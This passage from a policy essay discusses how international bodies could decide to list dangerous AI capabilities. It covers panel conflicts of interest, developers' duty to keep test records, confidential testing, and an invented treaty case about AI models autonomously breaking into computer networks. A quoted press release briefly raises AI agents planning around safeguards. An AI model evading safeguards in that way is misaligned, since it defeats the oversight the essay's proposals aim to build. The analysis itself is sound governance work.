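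The accompanying press release is worded less carefully. It describes whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can plan around them as an open question, then says in the next sentence that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". This is a small example of the shift from assumption to finding in the UN's documents on LSD. The panel also released the brief unedited, in time for a gathering of world leaders. Oweke had noted in June that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

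Four days later, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported on the panel's links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. An acknowledged conflict strengthens the case for publishing the amounts and conditions of funding, even though it does not show that a donor changed a finding. Readers need those details to judge how much a link matters.

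### A stricter panel in Europe

The European Union's scientific panel on AI is closer to a listing committee, because its tasks include advising on which general-purpose models to classify as a systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). Under its founding regulation (European Union, 2025), experts should be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce employees on the UN panel would probably not qualify by that standard.

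The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) argued that the panel should avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. A panel that follows this standard loses people who have recently built or tested the most advanced models.

European experts have less freedom to set their own procedures than the UN's experts do. According to the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), they adopt their procedures by simple majority, but only if their secretariat proposes the procedures and agrees to them. They must also review the procedures at least every two years.

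### Making developers produce the evidence

Casper and colleagues propose fifteen process rules intended to create the evidence a panel would need to make its judgments. The public would see redacted versions of developers' safety documents, and regulators would see the full versions.

This would be compulsory because companies have a motive not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that warns firms against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may use the document in court. If a treaty listed capabilities based on developers' records but left record-keeping up to them, the company that tested least would face the lowest risk of a listing.

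Casper and colleagues surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025. The EU had nine of the fifteen rules fully in place, and China and South Korea had three each. None of the seven fully required an independent risk assessment, although China, the EU and South Korea did so in part. Only the EU had a rule in force for reporting incidents. None of the seven let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, a power Casper and colleagues want courts to have so that falling behind good practice becomes expensive.

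### Repeating a test without seeing the model

Independent tests are harder to arrange when a company will not hand over its model and the tester will not reveal the questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a separate group that advises the Secretary-General, describes a way to keep both secret during a test in *Verification of Frontier AI*. The developer supplies the model and the tester supplies the questions. Both sides inspect the program that will test the model, then run it on a chip that hides each side's material from the other and releases only the result.

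Some recent chips can already provide this secrecy, but the board cautions that it would probably not hold against every government's spies. For more sensitive work, rival states could build and guard a data centre together. The board also considered chips that could prove to another country what they had been used for. Experts' estimates for these ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

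### Dissent, advance thresholds and expiry dates

A University of Oxford white paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), recommended that the UN panel publish notes of dissenting opinions and settle some matters by a two-thirds vote. It also suggested allowing no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group. Tucker and colleagues also argued for visible dissent a year later.

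The panel's mandate is to record scientific disagreements as well as consensus. However, The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, said it had included only findings with broad scientific support. This is cautious in that it excludes wild claims, but it also excludes well-founded warnings and doubts held by a minority of scientists.

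Regulators and companies already set some AI thresholds in advance. The EU has a compute threshold, and the UN panel notes that leading developers restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. But a company can change its own threshold, and any threshold is of limited use if testers can choose afterwards which test counts. Suppose they run 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a campaigner could build a case on that test alone. A producer could likewise publish only a test that raised no alarm about a dangerous model. Medical researchers guard against such selection by registering a trial's main outcome before the trial begins. Using this safeguard for AI listings is so far only a proposal borrowed from medicine.

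The same is true of listings that lapse unless governments renew them. Finke's expiry date applies to the whole draft AI agreement, and the 30-day limit in Scher and colleagues' draft applies to emergency changes. None of the drafts puts an expiry date on an individual listed capability. The Stockholm Convention has expiry dates for some exemptions, such as the one for inhalers, but not for listings. An expiry date on a listing would put pressure on those who want control, rather than on those who want to escape it.

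### What governments have agreed so far

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). At the close of the summit, he asked them only "to begin discussions" (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

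Guterres proposed that countries start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to use comparable assessments and common terms, and to share lessons from serious incidents. He did not propose a control list, though these measures would be useful foundations for one.

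Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the work would fall to a successor whom governments had not yet chosen. The next annual report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. That is six months before his deadline.

Some governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that month that six countries and ten companies had joined, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limit on risk. Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He suggested requiring agreement with the principles for access to markets, which would give the call the force it lacks.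 The United States has preferred a voluntary code of conduct, which American technology executives accepted in September.

### An invented case: attacks on well-defended networks

Everything in this case is invented. Sixty governments belong to an AI treaty with a committee of 15 experts. If they list a capability, any developer whose model has it must pass an outside assessment and protect the model's files before release.

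On 1 February, Country A proposes to list the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. In its file, it cites tests in which an AI model from a company in Country B took over a network in 9 of 30 attempts. It declares that the company's main competitor is based in Country A.

The treaty requires developers to hand over all their test records, including failures. The records show that the company also tested the model on two other networks, where it succeeded in only 3 of 60 attempts. The overall success rate is therefore 12 in 90, or 13%, rather than the 30% in the proposal. Two committee members step aside from the decision because one works for the company and the other for its competitor, but they may still answer questions.

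In March, before any new tests, the committee sets the evidence threshold. Testers must be 95% confident that the model succeeds in more than 5% of attempts, each lasting no more than 48 hours. Governments also state their estimates that missing a real danger would cost $40 billion, a needless listing would cost $4 billion, and the controls would prevent half of the loss.

From April to June, two institutes from other countries repeat the test, making 50 attempts each on newly built networks that the company has not seen. The model succeeds in 12 of the 100 attempts. The 95% range runs from about 6% to 20%, so the result passes.

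**The estimate.** A 12% success rate is not a 12% chance of disaster, which also depends on who would use the model and whether defenders would notice. In July the 13 remaining experts each estimate the chance that, without a listing, such attacks would cause a disaster of the stated size within two years. Their median is 25%. By the earlier break-even rule, governments should list the capability if that chance exceeds

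*C* / (*C* + *eL*) = 4 / (4 + 0.5 × 40) ≈ 17%

If the danger has a 25% chance of being real, a listing would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion at an expected cost of $3 billion. If the controls cost $4 billion even when the danger is real, as a delay to a useful product might, the threshold for listing rises to 20%, still below the 25% estimate.

Two experts publish a dissent that puts the chance at 10%, because no human staff were watching the test networks. At that figure, the listing would cost more than it saved. The company argues instead that criminals could download similar models from countries outside the treaty. If so, the controls might prevent only a quarter of the loss. The threshold would then be 29%, and the listing would fail even on the majority's estimate. Readers can see that this is the company's best argument only because the figures are published.

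Governments comment in August and vote on 1 September. Listing requires 40 of the 60 votes, and the proposal gets 41. Every government must give written reasons for its vote, whereas the 1971 drug convention requires them only from states that opt out of some controls. In its reasons, Country B cites the company's argument about downloadable models, and other governments can check that argument against the file.

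The listing expires after two years unless governments renew it. Renewal needs only 31 votes, because if it needed 40, two governments could end the listing by changing their minds. If the review is late, the listing continues for only three months, so neither side gains much by stalling. By the time of the review, network owners have used AI to find and repair most of the flaws in their networks. A newer model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts, and the experts' median estimate falls to 9%. Only 22 governments vote to renew, so the listing ends.

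The table shows what each safeguard cost.

| Safeguard | Origin | Time | Secrecy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test records | Proposed for AI | 1 month | The company reveals its failures to the committee | None lost |
| Stepping aside | Proposed for AI, on older models | None | Members reveal their employers and investments | Two votes lost, including that of the only specialist in AI-run attacks |
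| Threshold fixed in advance | Partly proposed for AI; the registered pass mark comes from medicine | 1 month | Governments reveal how they value the stakes | Experts cannot improve the test once it starts |
| Independent repeat | Proposed for AI | 3 months | Outsiders cannot inspect the test networks | Few institutes have the skill |
| Published dissent | Proposed for AI | None | Dissenters lose their privacy | Some experts may refuse to serve |
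| Expiry date | Borrowed | 6 months of review every two years | New test networks must stay secret too | The same few specialists have to return |

The safeguards account for five of the seven months between proposal and vote. Seven months is fast for a treaty but slow compared with the pace of AI development. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, task length would grow to between two and three and a half times its starting level before the vote. The listing would still cover the newer systems because it specifies an ability rather than a model.

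Governments could impose a provisional listing in March, once the committee had the full records, and let it lapse on 1 September unless the vote confirmed it. For those six months, the controls would rest on tests that nobody outside the company had repeated. If the institutes then failed to reproduce the results, the company would bear any losses the controls had caused.
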